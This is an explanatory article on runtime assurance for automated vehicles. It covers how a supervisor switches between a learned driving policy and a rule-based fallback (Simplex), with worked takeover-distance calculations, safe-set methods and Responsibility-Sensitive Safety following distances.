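# Switching between a learned driving policy and a rule-based fallback controller

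## What are the learned policy, the fallback and the supervisor?

Some automated vehicles and robots have more than one controller for the same job. A learned policy, trained from data, normally drives. A fallback controller, which is simpler and usually written as a set of rules, can take over. A third component, the supervisor, checks the learned policy's planned action many times a second and selects which controller acts. Runtime assurance is the general name for checking a controller while it runs when engineers cannot prove in advance that it is safe.

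Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, demonstrate these parts in a simulation built from recorded traffic. As a car nears an intersection, another vehicle, crossing late, turns left across its path. The car's learned planner and a rule-based planner that this particular system runs alongside it have proposed nearly identical trajectories through the intersection. The supervisor projects the other vehicle's motion forward, finds that both trajectories would lead to a collision, and rejects them. The system then uses its remaining option, an emergency-stop routine that brakes in a straight line, and the car passes safely behind the other vehicle. When the supervisor's check is switched off, the car hits the other vehicle.

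The supervisor receives the current state x and the input that the learned policy proposes, u_des (for "desired"), and passes one input on to the vehicle, u_act (for "actual"). This notation comes from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022). In a switching system, u_act is either u_des, unchanged, or the fallback controller's output. A safety filter, a rival approach discussed near the end, may instead alter u_des slightly. In the intersection scene, the supervisor receives x and u_des and passes on u_act ten times a second.

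A late output from the neural network can be as bad as a wrong one. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) therefore run the network under an ordinary operating system and keep the supervisor and the fallback in an isolated part of the same chip. If the network misses its deadline, the supervisor can switch to the fallback just as it would for a dangerous output. The isolation also prevents an attack on the network's part of the chip from reaching the supervisor and the fallback, which have to stay trustworthy.

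### How the two kinds of planner arrive at a trajectory

A trajectory here is a list of the car's future positions, headings and speeds at equal time intervals. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical learned planner, built at Toyota's Woven Planet. The planner takes in the recent positions of the car and of the objects its sensors have detected, along with the map, the traffic lights and the route. A small network turns each object and map element into a vector, and a Transformer (the architecture behind language models) combines the vectors into one summary of the scene. Further layers output two numbers for every future time step, the jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) and the curvature of the path. A simple model of vehicle motion uses these to calculate speeds and positions, clipping any values beyond the car's physical limits. The network was trained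 on 300 hours of expert human driving to reduce the distance between its planned positions and the human driver's.

No step of that procedure contains an instruction such as "do not hit the bus". In simulation, the network planned paths into large vehicles. Vitelli and colleagues say this happened because the network treated all vehicles as roughly the same size.

A rule-based planner works from the other end. PDM-Closed, which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, introduced, is the standard example, and it turns up repeatedly in later work. It first searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and takes their centerline as the path. Speed along that path comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula more than twenty years old:

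dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (g/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, a the acceleration limit, s the distance to the vehicle ahead and g the safety margin. Engineers set the exponent δ by hand. On an empty road, the last term vanishes and the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. As s shrinks towards g, the last term grows towards 1 and cancels the acceleration.

Dauner and colleagues found that no single target speed worked everywhere, because the car drove either aggressively or too timidly. PDM-Closed therefore runs the formula at five target speeds (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the speed limit) and tries each at three lateral positions, on the centerline and one meter to either side, which gives 15 proposals. The planner assumes that all other road users keep their present speed and direction. It simulates each proposal for four seconds, including the errors the car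 would make in tracking it, and scores the result for traffic rules, progress and comfort. It picks the proposal with the highest score, but brakes if that proposal would lead to a collision within two seconds.

An engineer can trace any decision PDM-Closed makes to a score in a table. However, the planner does only what someone programmed it to do, so it cannot change lanes, for instance.

### From factory upgrades to neural networks

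The idea of pairing an untrusted controller with a trusted one predates the present interest in learning. It began with the worry that changing control software could break a working system. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a better production process and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify that code had stopped the whole line.

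Engineers then usually provided redundancy by running copies of the same software on several computers and following the majority, which protects against a broken computer but not against a bug that every copy shares. This method also led to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them however good the new software is, but if they upgrade the majority, any bug in the new software brings down the system.

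They let the redundant parts produce different outputs, provided that each part meets the safety requirements. An airliner's oxygen masks, for example, back up its pressurized cabin. They are less comfortable than the cabin air, but they keep the passengers alive. The Simplex architecture applies this idea to control software, with an unverified controller, a verified fallback and a verified supervisor. In a demonstration, the team balanced an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the control program while it ran, even if they introduced bugs. The audience could improve the balancing but could not make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the same scheme to a deposition process used in making semiconductors.

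Sha generalized the argument in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Foo's slides on the paper, its main point is that building several different versions of a program can raise or lower reliability, and that the important thing is to have a simple core that reliably performs the critical functions. As a toy example, a system could sort a list with a fast, unverified program, check that the output is in order and complete, and, if it isn't, sort the list again with a slow routine that has been proven correct.

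Neural networks fit the role of the unverified program because they are so hard to verify. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, write that formal proof methods do not scale to networks with millions or billions of parameters, and that showing reliability by testing alone would take a prohibitive number of tests. Running several copies of a network does not solve the problem, because the copies remain exposed to the correlated and design-level faults common in learned components (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). Simplex avoids the problem because its safety argument rests on the supervisor and the fallback and does not depend on how the network works. Hobbs and colleagues add that verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. This helps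 developers who retrain a driving policy every few weeks, just as it helps the factory manager.

The revival now extends to vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for them with a Simplex layer at the bottom. A similar design is already on sale in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, whose driving software NVIDIA describes as an end-to-end AI stack with a classical safety stack running in parallel. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts. That sounds like a supervisor, but a company's list of parts is weak evidence of how the switching works.

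### Why a worse driver can be a good fallback

Musau and colleagues borrow an analogy from earlier work on Simplex, in which the learned policy is a student driver and the fallback is an instructor with a second steering wheel and set of brakes. The student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in. An instructor is normally the better driver, but a fallback controller does not have to be. It only has to keep the car out of trouble from the moment it takes over, so it is much easier to write and check than a controller that must also reach the destination, keep the passengers comfortable and merge gracefully. Vitelli and colleagues likewise note that it is very hard to write a formula that trades comfort against progress the way a human does, but comparatively easy to write rules such as "do not overlap with an obstacle" and "do not turn tighter than the car can".

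A weak fallback forces the supervisor to interrupt the learned policy earlier and more often. The supervisor has to act while the car is inside the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep it safe, and this region is smaller for a less capable fallback. Musau and colleagues remark that, at the extreme, a supervisor that always picks the fallback is perfectly safe but useless.

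### Commands or trajectories, one fallback or several

Systems called Simplex can differ in what they switch. In Musau and colleagues' one-tenth-scale racing car, the supervisor switches between control commands. It takes the learned policy's current command, computes every state the car could reach under it over a short horizon, and hands control to the fallback if that set touches an obstacle. Because a command covers only an instant, the supervisor has to make an assumption about the commands that follow.

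*SafetyNet* and *Mosaic* switch between planned trajectories. Each plan covers several seconds, so the supervisor can compare the whole intended path with the predicted paths of other road users. A separate tracking controller then turns the selected plan into steering and braking. The car drives only the start of each plan, because a new plan replaces it at the next step. Dauner and colleagues note that the tracking controller in the nuPlan simulator uses only the first two seconds of each plan.

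The number of controllers also varies. *SafetyNet* has one learned planner, but its fallback generates a set of candidates (hold speed, keep distance, stop) and executes the safe one closest to the rejected plan. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) gives a mobile robot several verified fallbacks and also lets the supervisor switch between them, for example to recover faster.

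*Mosaic* ranks its controllers in two tiers. The upper tier holds two planners, PDM-Closed and a version of the learned planner FlowDrive with some post-processing. The supervisor discards any plan that fails the collision check and uses the higher-scoring of those that remain, so it can choose PDM-Closed even when FlowDrive's plan passes. If both plans fail, it makes an emergency stop, which isn't checked because there is no further fallback. Le Large and colleagues set this stop to brake at 8 m/s², about twice as hard as the emergency brakes built into the two planners. At least one planner failed the check in 0.70 percent of time steps, but both failed in only 0.12 percent, so when a plan was rejected, the supervisor could usually use the other one instead of making an emergency stop.

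### The test beds

Most driving results in this field come from closed-loop simulation, in which the planner's decisions change what happens next. Open-loop testing instead compares a plan with what a human driver did in a recording, and it can mislead badly. Dauner and colleagues found that the planners that best matched the recording tended to drive worse.

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced CARLA, an open-source simulator with artificial towns, in *CARLA* (2017). Its driving score, at most 100, is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. Under the *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, hitting one pedestrian halves the score. The rules have changed between versions, and scores from different protocols are not comparable. For example, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites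 one model that scores 66 or 74 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, depending on the scoring rule for slow driving.

nuPlan replays real traffic. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, built it from 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and the planner under test takes over the recording car for 15 seconds at a time. Other vehicles either follow their recorded paths or react by the car-following formula above. The score runs from 0 to 100 and averages progress, comfort, speeding and safety margins, but an at-fault collision usually sends the whole scenario to zero, and so can failing to make progress. A fallback that simply parks the car therefore scores badly. nuPlan also gives the planner the position of every road user as recorded, so a supervisor tested there never has to cope with a camera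 that missed a pedestrian.

PDM-Closed scored 92 on nuPlan's reactive test in 2023, while the best purely learned planner that Dauner and colleagues tried scored 72. (Learned planners have since caught up; Le Large and colleagues list one at 93.8.) In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) suspected that such scores reflected the test more than the planner. They built interPlan, a set of 80 nuPlan scenes with added crash sites, construction zones, jaywalkers and compulsory lane changes, where a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero. PDM-Closed scored 42 overall and zero at the crash sites.

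## When must the fallback take over?

The fallback must take over while it can still prevent a collision, so checking that the car will not hit anything at the next time step is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car will not have hit the wall a hundredth of a second later, so a supervisor that checked only that far ahead would leave the learned policy in control, even though braking could no longer prevent the crash. In another of their examples, an aircraft flying in formation must stay at least 30 meters from its leader. It can be just outside that distance but closing too fast to stay outside it by turning, climbing or descending.

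An unsafe state is one in which the harm has already happened, such as when the car overlaps an obstacle. In some other states, a crash is inevitable because no command the vehicle can physically carry out will prevent it. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the car safe. It excludes all of the states above, as well as some from which only a better controller could escape. For example, if the fallback can only brake, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop is outside the region, even if swerving would still save it. Hobbs and colleagues use the name viability kernel for the largest region that any controller could keep safe, and the recoverable region of a particular fallback lies inside it.

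A command is recoverable if it leaves the car inside the recoverable region at the next time step. The supervisor lets the learned policy's commands through while they are recoverable and switches to the fallback at the first one that isn't.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, put these definitions into symbols. Let f(x, u) be the state one time step after the vehicle applies command u in state x, let U be the set of unsafe states, and let u_b(x) be the fallback's command in state x. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states for which

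R ∩ U = ∅, and f(x, u_b(x)) ∈ R for every x in R.

The first condition ensures that R contains no crash states. Under the second, a vehicle that starts in R and follows the fallback is still in R after one step, and therefore after every later step. A command u is recoverable in state x if f(x, u) ∈ R. The takeover condition must hold whenever u_des is not recoverable in the current state x. It may also hold at other times, which reduces performance but not safety.

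Yang, Islam and colleagues prove by induction in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* that such a rule works. The system starts in a recoverable state. At each check, either the learned policy's command keeps the next state recoverable, or the supervisor hands control to the fallback immediately, while the current state is still recoverable. Yang and colleagues also require every state the system can reach between two checks to be safe. Otherwise, a fast vehicle could pass through an obstacle between checks and reach a state that appears acceptable at the next one.

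### A worked example

The simplest fallback brakes as hard as it can, and Phan and colleagues use it to illustrate the recoverable region of a small rover. Braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the rover travels v²/(2a) before it stops. The rover is in the recoverable region if this distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

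Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a fallback that brakes at 6 m/s². It needs 15²/12 = 18.75 m to stop. That would be the right takeover distance if the brakes responded the instant something went wrong. In practice, the supervisor checks only at intervals, the calculation takes time and the brakes need a moment to build up force. Suppose that these delays add up to τ = 0.4 s, and that the learned policy may accelerate at up to p = 2 m/s² in the meantime. The takeover distance is then

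d = vτ + ½pτ² + (v + pτ)²/(2a).

The first two terms are the distance covered during the delay, 6 m + 0.16 m. When the delay ends, the car is moving at 15.8 m/s and needs another 20.8 m to stop, for a total of about 27 m. Most of the additional 8.2 m is the 6 m that the car travels in 0.4 s at its original speed.

On a wet road, the same brakes might slow the car at only 4 m/s². The table shows the effects of this lower deceleration, a higher speed, and stronger brakes.

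| Speed | Fallback's braking | Braking distance alone | Takeover distance with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 6 m/s² (dry road) | 18.75 m | 27.0 m |
| 15 m/s | 4 m/s² (wet road) | 28.1 m | 37.4 m |
| 30 m/s | 6 m/s² | 75.0 m | 91.2 m |
| 15 m/s | 8 m/s² (stronger brakes) | 14.1 m | 21.8 m |

The car needs more warning time at higher speeds because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. On the dry road, it needs 1.8 seconds at 15 m/s but 3.0 seconds at 30 m/s. A fixed rule such as "take over when the obstacle is two seconds away" would therefore act too late at 30 m/s.

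### From the region to a takeover condition

Phan and colleagues list three ways of deciding whether a proposed command is recoverable. The one that needs the least computation is to shrink the region in advance by the most that the state can change in one time step, and to take over whenever the car leaves the smaller region. The supervisor then doesn't need to check the learned policy's proposed command. The 27 m threshold works this way, since it is calculated for the hardest possible acceleration. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) also uses an inner region for the main controller and a larger one for the backup, which must take over after the system leaves the inner region and before it leaves the outer one. The drawback of shrinking the region in advance is that the supervisor will interrupt a learned policy that has already begun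 to brake.

Alternatively, the supervisor can simulate the proposed command for one step and check whether the result is still in the region. Suppose the learned policy brakes gently, at 2 m/s², for the whole 0.4 s delay. The car then covers 5.84 m and slows to 14.2 m/s, so the takeover can wait until the obstacle is 22.6 m away. This gives the learned policy more than 4 m of extra distance to deal with the obstacle before the fallback takes over. However, a single simulation is enough only if the model predicts exactly one outcome and that outcome is correct.

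If the outcome is uncertain, the supervisor can compute every state that the car could reach in one step and take over if any of them lies outside the region. If the true speed could be from 14.5 to 15.5 m/s and the gentle braking from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s², the worst combination puts the takeover at 24.6 m. This is more cautious than the single simulation but less cautious than the fixed margin. The calculation is harder, though, and has to finish before the next decision is due. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* gives a guaranteed upper limit of 32.861 milliseconds for such a calculation on a small microprocessor, using an algorithm whose precision can be set according to the time left. Where even this is too slow, Yang and colleagues suggest dividing the states and commands into blocks, computing the reachable states for each block beforehand and looking up the answer while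 driving.

### Regions computed in advance

All three tests require knowing where the recoverable region ends. For a car braking in a straight line, one line of algebra gives this boundary, but for most systems nobody can derive a formula for it. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish explicit safe sets, whose boundary engineers compute beforehand, from implicit ones, where the supervisor checks one state at a time by simulating the fallback from it.

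Their main example is the double integrator, an object that moves along a line and whose acceleration the controller sets directly. The position is x₁, the velocity is x₂, the acceleration u can be anything from −1 to 1, and there is an obstacle at x₁ = 0. The object approaches from negative positions. While it is moving towards the obstacle, it is safe if

h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0.

This is again the stopping rule, which for a = 1 requires that the stopping distance x₂²/2 not exceed the remaining distance −x₁. In the simulation, the object starts at rest 1.75 units from the obstacle, the main controller applies full acceleration towards it, and the supervisor selects a controller ten times per unit of time. After 1.3 time units, the object is 0.905 units away and moving at a speed of 1.3. One more step of acceleration would bring it to 0.77 units away at a speed of 1.4, when it would need 0.98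 units to stop. The supervisor therefore switches now, and the fallback stops the object within 0.845 of the remaining 0.905 units.

Where there is no such formula, engineers can look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that shrinks for as long as the fallback is in charge. If the energy is below some limit now, it stays below that limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the same object a fallback that acts like a damped spring, u = −x₁ − x₂, and require both position and velocity to stay between −1 and 1. Their function is

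V(x) = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

Under the fallback, V changes at a rate of −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at rest in the center. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse that fits inside the permitted square, so the fallback keeps the system in the square from any of those states. But the ellipse covers only about 69 percent of the square, and a supervisor using it would take over unnecessarily in some corner states that are also recoverable. Yang and colleagues add that the standard way of finding such functions is fast but limited to systems with linear dynamics and a linear fallback.

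A barrier certificate has to meet a weaker requirement, which doesn't include bringing the system to rest. It is a function B that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative where the system starts, and never increases while the fallback is in charge, so the system cannot reach an unsafe state. This matters for one of Yang and colleagues' two test cases, a water tank whose level keeps rising and falling between limits. The tank must not run down to 0 or fill to 11, and they proved that the fallback could recover from any level between 0.04 and 10.97.

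The result was weaker for their other case, a car that has to stop at a sign. The sign stood at position 11.3, but the software could find a certificate only when they treated it as standing at 10, so the car would have to stop 1.3 units early. Both searches took less than two seconds, but one system had only one continuous variable and the other only two. Yang and colleagues also had to adjust the models slightly to suit the software. Because such software sometimes returns wrong answers, they used a separate program to check each certificate.

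Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can find the viability kernel itself. It models driving as a game between the controller and worst-case disturbances, and works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which the controller cannot guarantee safety. The classical method does this on a grid covering all combinations of the state variables. With 50 points per variable, two variables need 2,500 grid points and six need about 16 billion. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) puts the practical limit on standard hardware at roughly six variables. A car described by two position coordinates, heading and speed has four variables, and adding another vehicle makes eight unless engineers can combine some of them. The kernel also assumes the best possible controller, so a supervisor that relies on it needs a fallback that can drive that well.

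Neural networks can replace the grid. Feng and Sahin (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate results on problems with up to 80 variables, and a safety filter they trained this way prevented collisions on a physical model car. But *ConDR* (2026) explains that errors of one sign in the learned function cause it to classify unsafe states as safe, while errors of the other sign only make the supervisor too cautious. It therefore trains the network to err on the cautious side. A neural network is an awkward choice for this part of a Simplex system, because the safety argument was supposed to rest on the parts that engineers can verify. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) instead runs a solver on a graphics processor inside the robot's control loop.

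Explicit sets take all this preparation, but they let the supervisor decide quickly while driving. Jäger and colleagues needed about 100 minutes on a laptop to verify one configuration of their robot's fallback, and they searched through 24 configurations. The supervisor then took an average of 0.028 milliseconds per decision.

### Simulating the fallback instead

An implicit safe set needs no formula for its boundary. At each step, the supervisor computes the state that the learned policy's command would lead to, then simulates the fallback from there for a fixed time. It accepts the command if the simulated vehicle avoids unsafe states throughout and finishes in a backup set, a small set of end states already known to be safe under the fallback. For the double integrator, Hobbs and colleagues choose the states in which the object is in front of the obstacle and either standing still or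 moving away. After 1.3 time units, the supervisor would simulate full braking from a distance of 0.77 and a speed of 1.4. The simulated object would hit the obstacle, so the supervisor would hand over at the same moment as before. Hobbs and colleagues found that the explicit and implicit versions behaved almost identically. However, the implicit version has to simulate about 14 steps of braking for that decision, while the explicit version evaluates a single formula.

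The backup set turns a short simulation into a guarantee without a time limit. Suppose the car from the worked example is travelling at 15 m/s, 18.5 m from the obstacle, and the supervisor simulates two seconds of braking at 6 m/s². The simulated car covers 18 m and hits nothing, but it is still moving at 3 m/s and needs another 0.75 m to stop. A supervisor that checked only for collisions would approve, and the car would crash. Requiring the simulation to end with the car at a standstill reveals the problem.

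Engineers usually choose backup sets from their knowledge of the vehicle. For a car or a helicopter, the set can consist of states in which the vehicle is at rest. A fixed-wing airplane cannot stop in flight, so its backup set may be a circle that it can fly indefinitely. A spacecraft can use an orbit that keeps it clear of its target. Some of these sets are so thin that the slightest disturbance pushes the vehicle out, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend a fallback that pulls it back in. Where a car comes to rest also matters, since stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is unsafe.

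This approach copes with change better than a precomputed region does. If the road gets wet, the supervisor only has to lower the braking value in its simulation, whereas a precomputed region would have to be computed again. The approach also allows an unverified fallback, as long as the supervisor checks every simulated manoeuvre before relying on it and stores the last one that passed. If the fallback fails to produce a new safe manoeuvre, the vehicle follows the stored one to the backup set. Hobbs and colleagues cite systems in which the fallback is a black box, even a neural network.

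Simulated predictions get less accurate the further ahead they reach. Simulation also checks the manoeuvre only at separate moments, so it proves nothing about what happens in between unless engineers use fine steps or add a margin. A larger backup set helps because the simulated vehicle reaches it sooner. Engineers can therefore combine the two approaches by computing a modest region in advance, such as the ellipse for the damped spring, and having the supervisor simulate only the way back into it. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016) did something similar for an inverted pendulum, using reachable sets instead of single simulated paths. The main controller could operate in a region more than twice as large as with the earlier method, and the calculation was light enough for small embedded processors.

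### A better fallback gives the learned policy more freedom

The last row of the table shows this effect for the car. With brakes that achieve 8 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², the takeover can wait until the obstacle is 21.8 m away instead of 27 m. This gives the same learned policy about 5 m more in which to detect the obstacle and respond smoothly. Conversely, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* warns that a safe set trained by evaluating one fixed backup controller may be small or even empty if that controller is poor.

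A supervisor with several fallbacks can step in later than one with a single fallback, because a command is acceptable if any of them could recover from it. Jäger and colleagues tested this in simulation on a robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds and recorded how far the robot was from the path when the supervisor stepped in. With a fast fallback alone, the average was 0.39 m. Adding a slower fallback with a larger recoverable region raised it to 0.44 m. This modest gain required no change to the main controller.

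They also made the region depend on the path ahead. A fallback can recover from larger deviations on some bends than on others, so a single region valid for every bend must exclude any state that is unrecoverable on even one. Their supervisor estimates which curvatures the robot will meet during a recovery and combines only the regions for those curvatures.

The region from which the fallback is proven to recover can be much smaller than the region from which it actually can, because verification methods round in the cautious direction and the rounding errors accumulate. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for enlarging the proven region while the system runs. When the learned policy proposes a command that leads out of the region, the fallback takes over. The software then tries to prove that the fallback could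 have recovered from the state that command would have led to. If the proof succeeds, that state joins the region, and the supervisor does not interfere next time. If it fails, the software looks for a short sequence of commands that would lead back into the region and adds it to the fallback. This takes far less work than covering every state in advance, because the proofs concentrate on states the learned policy tends to visit.

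### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees from every method described here depend on the accuracy of a vehicle model. If the supervisor in the worked example uses a dry-road model on a wet road, it takes over 27 m from the obstacle instead of the 37 m needed. The car then hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s (33 km/h), even though the supervisor and the fallback both worked as designed.

Jäger and colleagues measured the effect of such errors on a robot. Their supervisor at first looked one control period (0.05 s) ahead. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, this kept the robot within its 1 m limit, and it never strayed more than 0.98 m from its path in thousands of runs with injected faults. In a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, it strayed by up to 3.3 m. The real robot, following circular paths, strayed by up to 11.4 m. Looking ten periods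 ahead fixed the problem in the simulator, but the real robot still broke the limit three times. It stayed within the limit in every configuration only when the supervisor looked fifteen periods ahead. They found that number by trial and error, so the evidence that the real robot is safe comes from tests rather than the proof. They suggest including wheel slip and actuator delays in the verification.

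Hobbs and colleagues describe the general remedy, which is to add a disturbance to the model that can take any value within stated bounds, and to require that the region hold for all of those values. For the car, this could mean allowing any braking from 4 to 6 m/s². The guarantee then covers wet roads, but the supervisor also takes over at 37 m on dry roads unless it can reliably tell wet roads from dry ones. The guarantee still doesn't cover ice, where braking can fall below 4 m/s².

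Delays also need an upper bound. In the worked example, each additional tenth of a second adds about 2 m to the takeover distance. Yang and colleagues assume that the supervisor samples the state at fixed intervals, that the learned policy's command stays constant between samples, and that the hardware does not fail. The average decision time is a poor guide to the upper bound. The slowest decision that Jäger and colleagues recorded took 4.13 milliseconds, almost 150 times the average. This was well within the control period, but they measured it and did not prove that no decision could take longer.

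Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the full state of the system. When sensors measure only part of it, they note, software can usually reconstruct the rest from past states and commands, but this is prone to error. If the speed sensor in the worked example reads 15 m/s when the car is doing 16 m/s, the takeover comes 3 m too late. A known maximum error can be added to the margin, which makes takeovers earlier, but larger sensor failures need other defenses. Filtering the measurements also involves a trade-off. Jäger and colleagues estimated the path's curvature from a window of neighboring waypoints. A window wide enough to smooth out the noise could miss the start of a sharp bend, but one narrow enough to catch the bend triggered false alarms.

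The obstacle in the worked example is also stationary. If the obstacle is another car, the recoverable region depends on what that car's driver does next.

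## How can the supervisor check safety among moving traffic?

The supervisor has to assume something about how other road users will move, because no car can protect itself against everything they could do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a busy highway, surrounded by other cars. If those cars steered into it, it could not avoid a crash. A supervisor that required safety against every possible movement would therefore have to keep the car off the road.

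The check must also be fast. In the cars described below, a new decision is due every 0.05 to 0.2 seconds. In that time, the supervisor must predict where all nearby road users could go and compare these predictions with the car's plan.

### A safe distance from the car in front

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It requires that the car never cause a crash, a weaker demand than never being in one. Human drivers already rely on assumptions about what others may reasonably do, and RSS turns these assumptions into numbers. For example, drivers allow for the car ahead braking hard, but not for it stopping instantly.

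Its simplest rule covers two cars in the same lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap between them is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max).

Here v_r is the rear car's speed, v_f the front car's speed and ρ the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a_acc during the response time and must then brake at b_min or harder, while b_max is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The first three terms are the same as in the takeover distance for a stationary obstacle, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers before it stops.

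For example, two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerating at up to 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers at most 10.25 m before braking, reaches at most 21 m/s, and needs up to another 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m, so the safe gap is 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving. The table shows how this gap changes with the assumed braking rates.

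| Own braking (b_min) | Lead car's braking (b_max) | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| 4 m/s² | unlimited | 65.4 m |
| 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m |

All these rows assume that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. The proof of the formula needs this condition because it ensures that the gap is smallest once both cars have stopped.

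Better brakes on the rear car help a great deal, as they did with the stationary obstacle. The lead car's maximum braking is harder to settle because the supervisor cannot determine what brakes that car has. If the supervisor assumes 8 m/s² and the lead car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car has 5 m too little room and hits the lead car at about 6 m/s. Assuming unlimited braking removes that risk, but the supervisor must then treat every car ahead as a stationary obstacle, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values so that all drivers, human or robotic, know what they may assume about each other.

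The formula also gives a condition for takeover, which is that the gap is dangerous when it is shorter than d_min. Once the gap becomes dangerous, the rear car may do anything for ρ seconds except accelerate harder than a_acc. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it must not set off again while the gap is dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't brake harder than b_max or reverse. The rear car sets off with a safe gap. The gap must become dangerous before any crash, and at that moment it is still just long enough for the response to succeed. When the gap is safe again, or the car sets off after a stop, the same argument applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked proof of this rule in the theorem prover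 KeYmaera X, and a way to translate the verified model into Python code so that the proof still applies.

The supervisor can check each surrounding car separately. Each one sets an upper limit on the supervised car's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of cars. This is possible because the safety rule never requires the supervised car to speed up. If it had to accelerate away from a fast car behind, this could conflict with braking for the car in front, and the supervisor would have to consider all the cars together.

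When two cars approach head-on, the safe distance must cover both stopping distances. With the numbers above and both cars braking at 4 m/s², it is 131 m. The model also has rules for cut-ins, right of way and places with limited visibility.

### Keeping a checked way out in store

The following-distance rule needs a fallback that reliably brakes at b_min. In a more crowded scene, avoiding a collision may take a combination of braking and steering that nobody could verify beforehand. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) therefore verify neither the learned policy nor the fallback in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. They rely on the stored manoeuvre introduced earlier, stored as a sequence of commands.

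The stored sequence must be permanently safe, which means that the vehicle stays safe while it executes the commands and then while it repeats the last one forever. For a car, the last command could be to remain parked at the side of the road. Each time step then goes as follows:

1. The learned policy proposes one command.
2. The fallback builds a candidate sequence that starts with this command and continues with its own commands for reaching safety.
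3. The supervisor checks the candidate by simulating it from the current state or, if there is uncertainty, by computing all the states it could lead to. If the candidate is permanently safe, it replaces the stored sequence. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the supervisor rejects it and keeps the old sequence.
4. The vehicle executes the first command of the stored sequence, and the supervisor deletes that command unless it is the only one left.

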